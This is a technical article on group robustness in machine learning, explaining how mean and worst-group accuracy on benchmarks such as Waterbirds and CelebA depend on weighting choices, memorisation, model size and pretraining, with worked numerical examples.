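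Compared with a test set that has the training mix, the balanced test set makes the estimate for the rare group about three times as precise and leaves the mean almost as precise. The invented Model A has an accuracy of 65% on waterbirds on land. The standard error of that estimate, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is about 1.9 points with the 642 waterbirds on land in the actual test set, and would be about 6 points with the 64 that a 95-to-5 split would have left. The training-weighted mean has a standard error of about 0.25 points on the actual test set, against about 0.23 points for the plain fraction correct on a test set of the same size with the training mix.

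*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (Kim, Lim and Song, 2022) follows the same rule but explains it, slightly inaccurately, as a way to reduce uncertainty about the accuracy on small groups. The extra photographs in the test set reduce that uncertainty, and the weighting corrects the mean for their addition.

On CelebA, weighting the groups by their training shares gives almost the same mean as the plain fraction correct because, as Kim and colleagues note, the test set has the same distribution of groups as the training set. They say the same of MultiNLI. A researcher who moves from CelebA to Waterbirds with the same evaluation code can therefore change the meaning of the "average" column without noticing. The Waterbirds page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, repeats the weighting rule, but a script that only counts correct answers on the downloaded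 test set will produce the test-weighted mean.

Readers cannot correct such a mix-up from the mean and worst-group accuracy alone. For example, the original ERM classifier has a published mean of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, and both of the following cases match those figures exactly. If landbirds on water and waterbirds on land both had an accuracy of 60%, the plain fraction correct would be just under 80%. If only waterbirds on land were at 60% and the remaining errors were all on waterbirds on water, it would be about 94%.

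### Data pruning under two different means

The choice of weights can change how a method is judged, as happened with a form of data pruning. Data pruning removes part of the training set before training to save computing time. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found that existing pruning methods often make models perform less evenly across classes. They proposed a method, also called DRoP, that protects the classes or groups where a model does badly.

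DRoP first trains a model briefly on the full dataset and measures its error rate on each group of a validation set. It then keeps a fraction of each group's training examples proportional to that group's error rate. If the fraction would exceed one, it keeps the whole group and divides the surplus among the other groups. The version that worked best removes examples at random within each group.

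Suppose the short run produced a model with the error rates of the invented Model A, and DRoP was set to keep 40% of the Waterbirds training set, or 1,918 photographs. It would keep all 184 landbirds on water, all 56 waterbirds on land, about 1,010 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, and only about 668 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The share of landbirds on land in the training set would fall from 73% to 35%.

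Vysogorets and colleagues tested DRoP on the real Waterbirds dataset, and it significantly improved worst-group accuracy. They first calculated the mean by the usual rule, with weights from the original training set. This mean fell sharply when pruning left 40% or less of the training photographs. They then recalculated the mean from the same models' predictions as the plain fraction of test photographs classified correctly, and random pruning with DRoP stayed strong relative to the other methods.

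This happens because DRoP removes mostly landbirds on land, which have 73% of the weight in the training-weighted mean but only 39% in the plain fraction correct. The two groups that DRoP protects most have 5% of the weight in the training-weighted mean but half in the plain fraction correct.

Vysogorets and colleagues write that the usual rule puts their method at a disadvantage. They are right, but the fall in the mean is real. A model trained on far fewer landbirds on land misclassifies more of them, which would hurt a user whose photographs resembled the original training set much more than one whose photographs resembled the test set. The experiment cannot show which user matters more, because the dataset is artificial.

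Pruning also makes "training shares" ambiguous, because the shares could come from the full training set or the pruned one. Vysogorets and colleagues were right to take the weights from the full set. Weights from the pruned set would have differed with every pruning method and amount of pruning, so the means would not have been comparable.

### Direct standardisation and post-stratification

Epidemiologists have long used the same calculation under the name direct standardisation. Old people die at higher rates than young people, so a town with many pensioners can have a high death rate even if it is a healthy place to live. To compare towns, an epidemiologist calculates the death rate in each age group of each town, then averages each town's rates, weighting each age group by its share of one standard population.

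Suppose 10% of the people in one town are over 65, and the yearly death rates are 2 per 1,000 for younger people and 40 per 1,000 for older people. In a second town, 30% are over 65, and the rates are lower, at 1 and 38 per 1,000. The overall death rate is 5.8 per 1,000 in the first town and 12.1 in the second. If both towns are weighted by a standard population in which 20% are over 65, the rates become 9.6 and 8.4, and the second town's rate is now lower, consistent with its lower rates in both age groups.

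In the Waterbirds rule, the four groups correspond to the age groups, and the training set corresponds to the standard population. Epidemiologists also have to choose a standard. For deaths from 1999 onwards, the United States replaced the age structure of 1940 with that of 2000. Because the 2000 population is older, the change raised the country's standardised death rates even though no more people had died. A standardised rate is useful for comparing places or years that share a standard, but its level means little unless the standard is known. The same is true of a mean accuracy and its group weights.

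Survey researchers call their version post-stratification. If a telephone poll reaches too many older people, the pollster can average the answers within each age group, then weight each group's average by the group's share of the census population instead of its share of the respondents. Equivalently, the pollster can weight each respondent by their age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

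For the Waterbirds test set, with the training set as the population, these weights are:

| Group | Weight of each test photograph |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1.87 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.10 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.11 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1.99 |

The training-weighted mean is the average of the 5,794 results, with each correct answer counting as its weight and each wrong answer as zero. Pollsters make the same correction, usually for an imbalance they did not want, whereas Sagawa and colleagues created theirs on purpose.

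Post-stratification depends on the same two assumptions as the guarantee about worst-group accuracy. Within each age group, the people who answered the telephone must resemble those who did not, and the poll must have reached every age group.

### Training for a chosen mean

*Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training data are limited, the weights used to compute a mean are usually not the best weights for training a model to have a high value of that mean.

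The standard method multiplies the loss on each training example by the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the training set. On average over possible training sets, the weighted loss of any fixed model equals its expected loss on the target population. But in a single finite training set, large weights on a few examples make the trained model depend heavily on which examples were collected. With equal weights for the four Waterbirds groups, the 56 waterbirds on land would together have as much influence as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

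Holstege and colleagues work out the best compromise for a simple case, a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercept (the constant term). Let p_tr be one group's share of the training set and p_te its share of the target population. For a large training set, the best training weight for that group is approximately

p* = (p_te + η p_tr) / (1 + η)

where

η = σ²(d + 1) / (n (a₁ − a₀)² p_tr (1 − p_tr))

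Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of input features, σ² the variance of the noise, and a₁ − a₀ the difference between the intercepts (a does not stand for accuracy here). The best weight lies between the training share and the target share. More data make η smaller and move the best weight toward the target share, while more noise or more features move it toward the training share.

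Suppose a group makes up 90% of the training set and 50% of the target population, the noise variance is 1, and the intercepts differ by 1. With 500 examples and 44 features, η is 1 and the best training weight for the group is 70%, halfway between the two shares. With 5,000 examples, the best weight is about 54%.

For neural networks, Holstege and colleagues use held-out data to search for good weights. They tested this by retraining only the last layer of networks already trained on Waterbirds, and measured success by the equal-weight mean. Standard weights gave a mean of 90.9%, and the optimised weights gave 92.0%. Worst-group accuracy also rose, from 82.6% to 85.4%. Training with equal weights was therefore not the best way to raise the equal-weight mean, even though that mean was the goal in both cases.

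### Better on every group, with a lower mean

The two towns above are an example of Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. One side of a comparison does better in every group but worse overall, because the two sides combine the groups in different proportions. In machine learning, this can happen when two papers report means with different group weights.

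Suppose one paper tests Model A and computes mean accuracy by the usual Waterbirds rule. A second paper tests a new model, Model C, and reports the plain fraction of test examples classified correctly.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 99.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 75% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 65% | 72% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 96% |
| Training-weighted mean | 96.8% | 97.7% |
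| Test-weighted mean | 85.4% | 88.5% |

Model C is more accurate than Model A on all four groups, so it has the higher mean whenever both models get the same weights. But the two papers use different weights. The first reports a mean of 96.8% for Model A, and the second reports 88.5% for Model C. A reader who compares these figures will conclude that Model C is 8.3 points worse.

That apparent gap has two parts. Let w_g be the training shares, v_g the test shares, and a_g and c_g the group accuracies of Models A and C. Then

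Σ_g v_g c_g − Σ_g w_g a_g = Σ_g v_g (c_g − a_g) + Σ_g (v_g − w_g) a_g

The first sum on the right is the real improvement, 3.0 points with the test shares. The second is the effect of changing the group weights on Model A's mean, a loss of 11.4 points. The paradox occurs whenever such a loss is larger than the improvement. When Waterbirds group accuracies differ as much as Model A's do, a new method would need a very large improvement to offset the change of weights.

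Model C has the lower published mean but the higher worst-group accuracy, 72% against 65%. It does not sacrifice average accuracy for robustness, but a reader who compares the models on both measures might conclude that it does.

The risk of mixing means that use different weights is greatest in tables that copy results from earlier papers, which is common because retraining every competing method takes a lot of computation. In Kim and colleagues' main table for subpopulation shift, the figures for nine of the eleven methods come from other papers. They used the training-share rule for their own Waterbirds results, as did the earlier work they built on. Roder and Schweighofer report plain fractions for Waterbirds, which would have to be recalculated from the group accuracies before they could go in the same column.

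## How a high mean and a low worst group occur in one model

The standard Waterbirds classifier has a mean accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Ordinary training causes this gap by producing a model that relies on the background, and the gap can be this wide because the rare groups have little weight in the training-weighted mean.

### How low the worst group can be for a given mean

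Suppose the worst group has weight w in the mean. For a given accuracy on that group, the mean is highest when the model makes no mistakes anywhere else, so

mean ≤ 1 − w × (1 − worst-group accuracy)

Rearranging gives a lower bound:

worst-group accuracy ≥ 1 − (1 − mean)/w

If the overall error rate, 1 − mean, is at least w, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the bound is useless. If the worst group is unknown, replacing w with the smallest group weight gives the most conservative bound.

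The Waterbirds classifier has an error rate of 2.7%, and waterbirds on land, the smallest group, make up 1.2% of the training data. The classifier could therefore get every waterbird on land wrong and still have the same mean accuracy. With that mean, its accuracy must be at least about 30% on landbirds on water, 88% on waterbirds on water and 96% on landbirds on land. The mean would have to be at least 99.5% to guarantee even 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land.

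An equal-weight mean is more informative about the worst group. If four groups have an equal-weight mean of 92.3%, the worst group has an accuracy of at least 1 − 7.7/25, or about 69%. The invented Model B has this mean and a worst-group accuracy of 90%, but a model with three perfect groups and one at 69% would have the same mean. The bound weakens as the number of groups grows. With 20 groups, the mean can be 95% even if the worst group has an accuracy of 0%.

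The bound shows only that a large gap is possible. A classifier that was 97.3% accurate on every group would have the same mean as the real one, so the gap has to be explained by how models learn.

### How a model learns a shortcut and memorises the exceptions

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies the process on artificial data. Each example has a core feature that depends on the label, a spurious feature that depends on the attribute, and its own random noise. In Waterbirds, these would be the bird, the background and the incidental details of one photograph. The attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The spurious feature also has a larger scale than the core feature, so the model learns it faster.

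Training then goes as follows:

1. The model first learns to use the spurious feature, because that reduces the loss fastest. It soon classifies nearly all the examples correctly where attribute and label agree.
2. Those examples now have a loss close to zero and barely affect the parameters. Most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions.
3. The model can reduce that loss in two ways. It can give more weight to the core feature, or it can use the noise in each exception to recognise that particular example.
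4. With enough noise to tell the examples apart, the model does the second. The training loss reaches zero before the model has come to rely on the core feature.

When Bayat and colleagues removed the noise, the model could no longer memorise. It still learned the spurious feature first, but then it shifted to the core feature and classified new exceptions correctly. They conclude that a spurious correlation is mostly harmful when combined with memorisation. They also prove that a linear model trained with many noise features and a very large training set classifies every training example correctly but predicts the attribute, not the label, on new examples, so its accuracy on new exceptions is zero.

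Real photographs always contain details that distinguish one from another, so memorisation is always an option for a large enough network.

### Evidence from trained networks

The first part of this account, that the model uses the background, is easy to test by changing only the background. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, did this with a small image network trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then in the ordinary way on Waterbirds. The network's accuracy on waterbirds on water was 92.0%. Mansouri then cut out the same birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% when the new background was also water and 40.6% when it was land. The birds were the same in both cases, so the drop of 52.6 points cannot come from harder birds or wrong labels. For landbirds on land, changing the type of background lowered accuracy by 26.7 points.

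Memorisation is harder to observe. Bayat and colleagues measure it with a score for each training photograph, which is the probability that the model gives to the correct label minus the probability it would give if that photograph had been missing from the training set. A high score means the model gets the photograph right largely because it trained on that photograph. They estimate the scores because retraining a network thousands of times would take too much computation. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, the minority groups had higher scores than the majority groups.

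In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for where in the network this happens. They trained a ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds and switched off the one to three neurons with the greatest influence on a group's loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the minority groups and by at most about 2 points on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, as expected if those neurons mainly served to recognise particular training photographs. In *FairDropout* (2025), which used CelebA, switching off the neurons that mattered most for individual blond men in the training set improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

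But memorisation explains only part of the low accuracy in the network that You and colleagues examined:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Accuracy falls by about 12 points from training to test in both minority groups and by less than 2 in the majority groups, which fits the memorisation account. However, the network misclassifies more than half of the landbirds on water even in its training set. Most of its errors on that group come from a shortcut that training did not correct, even through memorisation. Landbirds on water are the worst group but not the smallest, since the training set has three times as many of them as waterbirds on land.

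### Perfect training accuracy and a poor worst group

Sagawa and colleagues ran the experiments that made this problem widely known. They used a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. Both networks were pretrained, meaning they had already learned from another large dataset. They trained each one with ERM and with group DRO under three conditions. The first was standard training to convergence, where training continues until the model stops improving on the training data. The second added a much stronger L2 penalty, and the third stopped training early.

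| | ERM: mean, test | ERM: worst group, training | ERM: worst group, test | Group DRO: worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
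| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, ERM was at least 99.9% accurate on every group in the training data. On new photographs, its accuracy on CelebA's worst group was 41.1%, which no one could have predicted from the training results alone.

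Group DRO did no better on CelebA and hardly any better on MultiNLI, because both methods have the same solution once a model fits every training example. If every example has a loss near zero, every group does too, so the highest group loss is already about as low as it can be. On Waterbirds, however, Sagawa and colleagues report a rise in worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, although they write that they found no improvement under these conditions. Two models can both fit the training data perfectly and still differ on new data, and group DRO presumably led to a better one here because it put more weight on the rare groups before the losses got close to zero.

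An L2 penalty adds to the loss a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages fitting individual examples with large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised the multiplier from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Neither ERM nor group DRO could then fit the training set perfectly, and the choice between them began to matter. ERM kept the average loss low by fitting the rare groups less well. Group DRO kept its worst-group training accuracy at 97.5% on Waterbirds and 93.4% on CelebA, and retained most of that accuracy on the test set. For BERT on MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help.

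Early stopping had a similar effect, since it ends training before the model memorises much. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.0%, compared with 6.7% for ERM. Its mean accuracy was no more than 3 points below ERM's in any condition.

Even with a strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on the test set than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried a version of group DRO that adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, so training concentrates more on the group whose training loss is the least reliable guide to its loss on new data.

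The early-stopped ERM model is close to the rule that uses only the background, which has a mean accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. It seems to have completed the first step of the process above but not yet learned the exceptions. A high mean and a low worst group can therefore occur in a model that classifies the exceptions correctly in training but not on new data, or in one that never classified them correctly. Training accuracy by group distinguishes the two cases. Group DRO can help directly in the second case, but in the first it needs regularisation (a restriction, such as the L2 penalty, on how closely the model can fit its training data).

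The same rows are also evidence against the strongest version of the memorisation account. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% after a short run and 60.0% at convergence, and on CelebA it rose from 25.0% to 41.1%. If the model had only memorised the exceptions late in training, its accuracy on new ones would not have changed. So the model does learn something about birds by fitting the exceptions, though much less than a training accuracy of 100% suggests. On MultiNLI, longer training barely changed worst-group accuracy.

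### Why larger models can widen the gap

If memorising is part of the problem, a model with more capacity to memorise might do worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying the model's size. A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. For CelebA, they trained versions of a small image network with layers between 1 and 96 units wide. For Waterbirds, they took features from a fixed, pretrained network and trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of them. In the main experiments, they weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally.

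Mean accuracy improved with model size on both datasets, but worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the networks large enough to fit all the training data fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best worst-group accuracy was 73.4%, from a model with 90 random features, and no model that fitted the training data perfectly did better than 57.6%.

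These results are for reweighted training, though people sometimes cite them as if they applied to any large model. Under plain ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds. Larger models had higher mean accuracy, up to 95.4% on CelebA and 95.8% on Waterbirds, but their worst-group accuracy stayed where it was, so the gap widened.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain the harm by counting how many examples a model has to memorise. In Waterbirds, for example, a model that classifies by background has to memorise the 240 training photographs with the unusual background. If a model that classifies by the bird itself were wrong on 10% of photographs, because some birds are small or partly hidden, it would have to memorise about 480. Both models can reach zero training error, but the one that uses the background memorises half as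 many photographs. If training favours solutions that memorise less, it will favour that model.

A small model cannot memorise either set of photographs. If it used the background, its loss on the rare groups would stay high. Reweighting makes those groups count as much as the common ones, so the model gets a lower weighted loss by using the bird.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove this argument for a linear classifier. Training without a penalty converges to the direction of the classifier that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared parameters, and every memorised example adds to that sum. The sum need only grow with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but it grows with the size of the whole training set if the classifier uses the core feature alone. The proof requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, and a spurious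 feature with much less noise than the core feature. The claim that networks behave the same way is a hypothesis, which the paper's simulations support. In the simulations, larger models stopped doing worse on the worst group when the groups were equal in size or when the spurious feature carried no information.

The argument also implies that reweighting should do little for a large model, because a loss of zero multiplied by a large weight is still zero. Discarding most of the majority examples should help. If each Waterbirds group had only 56 training photographs, a model that used the background would have to memorise 112 of the 224, while one that used the bird would have to memorise about 22. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tried this on CelebA, where making the groups equal in size left only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on that subset had a worst-group accuracy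 of 84.9%, more than 10 points higher than the best reweighted network trained on all the data.

### What pretraining changes

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. An image network can be thought of as a series of layers that turn a photograph into a list of features, followed by a last layer that weights those features to give an answer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) examined what a network had learned separately from what it relied on. They kept the features fixed and trained a new last layer on held-out photographs with equal numbers from each group, a procedure called deep feature reweighting.

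On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM raised its worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%. The same procedure changed the worst-group accuracy of one trained with group DRO only from 90.6% to 90.0%. The ERM network's features therefore contained as much information about the birds as the group DRO network's did, and most of the difference between the two lay in how the last layer weighted those features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this in *ProME*. They save several versions of a network during training and refit the last layer of each before comparing them, because a version with a low worst-group accuracy may have the best features.

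Much of the information about birds comes from pretraining. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer trained on Waterbirds, had a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Izmailov and colleagues also compared pretrained networks with randomly initialized ones, training all of them on the benchmark and then refitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 94% with ordinary ImageNet pretraining and 56% without any. On CelebA, the figures were 88% and 86%. Pretraining probably matters less on CelebA because it has more than 30 times as many training photographs as Waterbirds.

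Without refitting, the choice of network also makes a large difference to worst-group accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues used ERM to train 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining on each of the two datasets. Networks with higher mean accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, each additional point of mean accuracy went with about 8 points of worst-group accuracy, although many of the weaker networks had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% whatever their mean. ConvNext Large, a newer network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 88.9% on the worst group with no special training. Its advantage over the ResNet-50 does not seem to come from the type of architecture, since Izmailov and colleagues found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks like ConvNext and vision transformers, the other main type.

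Better pretraining does not close the gap by itself on CelebA, where no network had a worst-group accuracy above 51% after ordinary training. The network with the highest worst-group accuracy, a ResNet-101, had a mean of 95.5%, while ConvNext XLarge had a mean of 96.2% and did worse on the worst group. Waterbirds is an unusually favourable case for pretraining because the larger version of ImageNet includes many of its bird species as labels. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features, particularly with large-scale pretraining.

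### The gap in more recent measurements

The gap also appears in more recent results from ordinary training. Weighting the test accuracies in You et al. (2025) by each group's share of the training data gives a mean of 94.0%, 58 points above the worst group's accuracy. The difference was 37 points in the original Waterbirds experiment, which used the same architecture. Worst-group accuracy can evidently vary by tens of points with the details of training while the mean changes by only a few.

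Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that had learned to match images with captions from the web. Such a model can classify a CelebA photograph without training on CelebA's labels, by comparing the photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The best of them had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, far above the 51% that Izmailov and colleagues found to be the limit for ordinary training on CelebA. Blond men are therefore not especially hard to recognise, and most of the gap on CelebA probably comes from training on data in which they are rare. However, a model that readily answers "blonde" will get more blond men right and also more dark-haired people wrong. Sarridis and colleagues give no mean accuracy for CelebA, so their figures do not show how large the gap is in these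 models.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model was better on ImageNet 25 times, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA's worst group, the larger model was worse 16 times, and the average change was a loss of 0.6 points. These models had no CelebA training labels to memorise, so the counting argument does not apply directly, but the mean and the worst group again failed to improve together. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes, the number of parameters had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy. Pretraining data mattered more than size. Models pretrained on 128 million unfiltered image-caption pairs averaged 40.6% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 86.2% for models pretrained on DFN-5B, a much larger and carefully filtered collection.

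For text, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* finds a much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, and attributes it to general improvements in language models since BERT. The gap between mean and worst-group accuracy can also be small when a strong pretrained model is combined with a training method that corrects for the shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a mean of 92.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds for a network pretrained on images and captions, using a method that gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly.

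## Whether raising the worst group lowers the mean

Raising worst-group accuracy can lower the mean, depending on how the mean weights the groups and on whether the model has become better at telling the labels apart or only predicts the rare label more often.

### A case where the cost is unavoidable

Suppose a classifier separates two classes using a single measurement x, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each class. The mean of x is 0 in the common class, which has 95% of the examples, and 2 in the rare class, which has the other 5%. Each class is one group. The classifier predicts the rare class whenever x is above a threshold t.

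Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The accuracy is Φ(t) on the common class and Φ(2 − t) on the rare class. Raising the threshold therefore increases accuracy on the common class and lowers it on the rare one.

| Threshold | Common class | Rare class | Mean with 95% and 5% weights | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.47 | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 65.6% |
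| 2.00 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 73.9% |
| 1.50 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 81.2% |
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A threshold of 2.47 gives the highest mean accuracy, and a threshold of 1 gives the highest worst-group accuracy. Moving from 2.47 to 1 raises worst-group accuracy by 52 points and lowers mean accuracy by about 12. A more complex rule based on x would not improve this trade-off, because a larger x is always stronger evidence for the rare class. A threshold therefore gives the highest possible accuracy on the common class for any given accuracy on the rare class.

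Raising accuracy on the rare class by the first 18 points lowers mean accuracy by 0.6 points, while raising it by the last 15 lowers the mean by 8. Small changes to the threshold hardly affect the mean near the threshold where it is highest, so accuracy on the rare class can be partly improved with little loss in mean accuracy.

The same change in threshold from 2.47 to 1 raises the equal-weight mean by more than 18 points. If the rare class made up more than about 22.5% of the examples in use, the threshold of 1 would have the higher mean.

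### The general formulas

Vysogorets and colleagues derive both thresholds for any two normal distributions, as the theoretical motivation for their pruning method. Let the classes have means μ₀ < μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and shares φ₀ and φ₁. Their error rates at threshold t are

R₀(t) = Φ((μ₀ − t)/σ₀) and R₁(t) = Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁)

The higher of the two error rates is lowest when they are equal, because moving t in either direction then raises one of them. Setting them equal gives

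t̂ = (μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀)/(σ₀ + σ₁)

The class shares do not appear in this formula. They do matter for the average error φ₀R₀ + φ₁R₁, which is lowest where an example is equally likely to have come from either class. If σ₀ < σ₁, and under some further conditions, that point is

t* = [μ₀σ₁² − μ₁σ₀² + σ₀σ₁ √((μ₀ − μ₁)² − 2(σ₀² − σ₁²) ln(φ₀σ₁/(φ₁σ₀)))] / (σ₁² − σ₀²)

This formula divides by zero when the standard deviations are equal. In that case the threshold is

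t* = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + σ² ln(φ₀/φ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀)

which for the example above is 1 + ln(19)/2, or 2.47.

The two thresholds coincide when φ₀/φ₁ = σ₀/σ₁. If the classes are equally spread out, this means equal shares, which is why equal weights removed the drop in mean accuracy above, but they do not always do so. Vysogorets and colleagues give an example with means of −1 and 1, standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, and equal shares. The threshold with the lowest average error has error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%, while the best threshold for the worst class has an error rate of 9.1% on both. Choosing the second threshold therefore raises the equal-weight mean error by a little over half a percentage point.

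### What better features would change

Choosing a threshold only selects a point on a fixed curve of mean against worst-group accuracy. A more informative measurement moves the whole curve.

Suppose the means of the two classes were 4 apart instead of 2, with everything else unchanged. The threshold with the highest mean accuracy would then get 99.7% on the common class and 89.7% on the rare one, for a mean of 99.2%. The threshold that maximises the minimum accuracy would get 97.7% on both. Choosing the second threshold over the first would lower the mean by 1.5 points, compared with about 12 before. Its mean of 97.7% is also higher than 96.0%, the highest mean possible with the old measurement. Comparing those two models would therefore show no loss in mean accuracy, even though anyone using the better measurement would still have to choose between the mean and the minimum.

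Raising the worst group's accuracy can lower the mean by much only if that accuracy remains well below 100%. If a model has a worst-group accuracy of 99%, for example, no other model can beat its mean by more than one point.

### When the shortcut carries real information

In a dataset like Waterbirds, ignoring the background can itself lower accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model of this situation. Each example has one normally distributed measurement for the label and another for the attribute, and a linear classifier combines the two in a weighted sum.

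Suppose the bird measurement alone identifies the bird 92.1% of the time, and the background measurement identifies the background equally well. Half of the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each kind are on their usual background. By Pan and colleagues' formulas, the linear classifier with the highest mean gives the background a little over half as much weight as the bird. It is right on 97.3% of birds on the usual background and 70.9% of the others, for a mean of 96.0%. A classifier that ignores the background is right on 92.1% of every group, so its mean is also 92.1%.

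Ignoring the background raises worst-group accuracy by 21 points and lowers the mean under the training mix by nearly 4 points. The equal-weight mean rises from 84.1% to 92.1%. The training-mix mean falls because the background is good evidence about an unclear bird as long as the training mix holds. If the bird were always easy to recognise, the background would add almost nothing, and ignoring it would barely lower that mean.

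### Costs in published experiments

With early stopping, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO had lower mean accuracy than ERM by 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI, which they summarise as a drop of 1 to 3 points. The Waterbirds mean weights each group by its share of the training data. On the other two datasets, training and test weights give almost the same mean.

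These drops in mean accuracy depend on the baseline. On Waterbirds, early-stopped group DRO's mean was 4.1 points below the 97.3% that ERM reached with standard training. With a strong L2 penalty, group DRO's mean was 96.6%, which is 0.9 points higher than ERM's with the same penalty and only 0.7 points below the best ERM result.

*Just Train Twice* reports a larger drop in mean accuracy for its method, JTT. JTT first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model in which those examples count many times over (100 times for Waterbirds). Of the methods compared, ERM had the highest mean accuracy on all four datasets, including CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments.

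| | ERM: mean | JTT: mean | Cost in points | ERM: worst group | JTT: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 93.3% | 4.0 | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 88.0% | 7.6 | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 78.6% | 3.8 | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 | 57.4% | 69.3% |

The average cost is 4.2 points, for an average gain of 16.2 points on the worst group.

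The Waterbirds means must be weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, because ERM's four group accuracies in the same paper (99.3%, 73.3%, 72.6% and 96.3%) average 97.3% only with those weights. They average 85.9% with test shares and 85.4% with equal weights. JTT's mean is at least 86.7% whatever the weights, so of these three weightings, it is lower than ERM's only with training shares.

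At least some of the drop in mean accuracy on CelebA is avoidable. Group DRO had a mean accuracy of 92.9% there and a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, both higher than JTT's. Group DRO has the advantage of group labels, but its result shows that a network of the same type can do well on the worst group with a much smaller drop in mean accuracy.

### Scaling the class scores after training

A fair comparison of methods would use the whole curve of mean against worst-group accuracy, not one point per method. Seo and Han (2025), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, trace such curves for trained networks. A network gives each class c a score ŷ_c. They multiply each score by a constant s_c and predict the class with the largest product:

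predicted class = argmax_c (s_c × ŷ_c)

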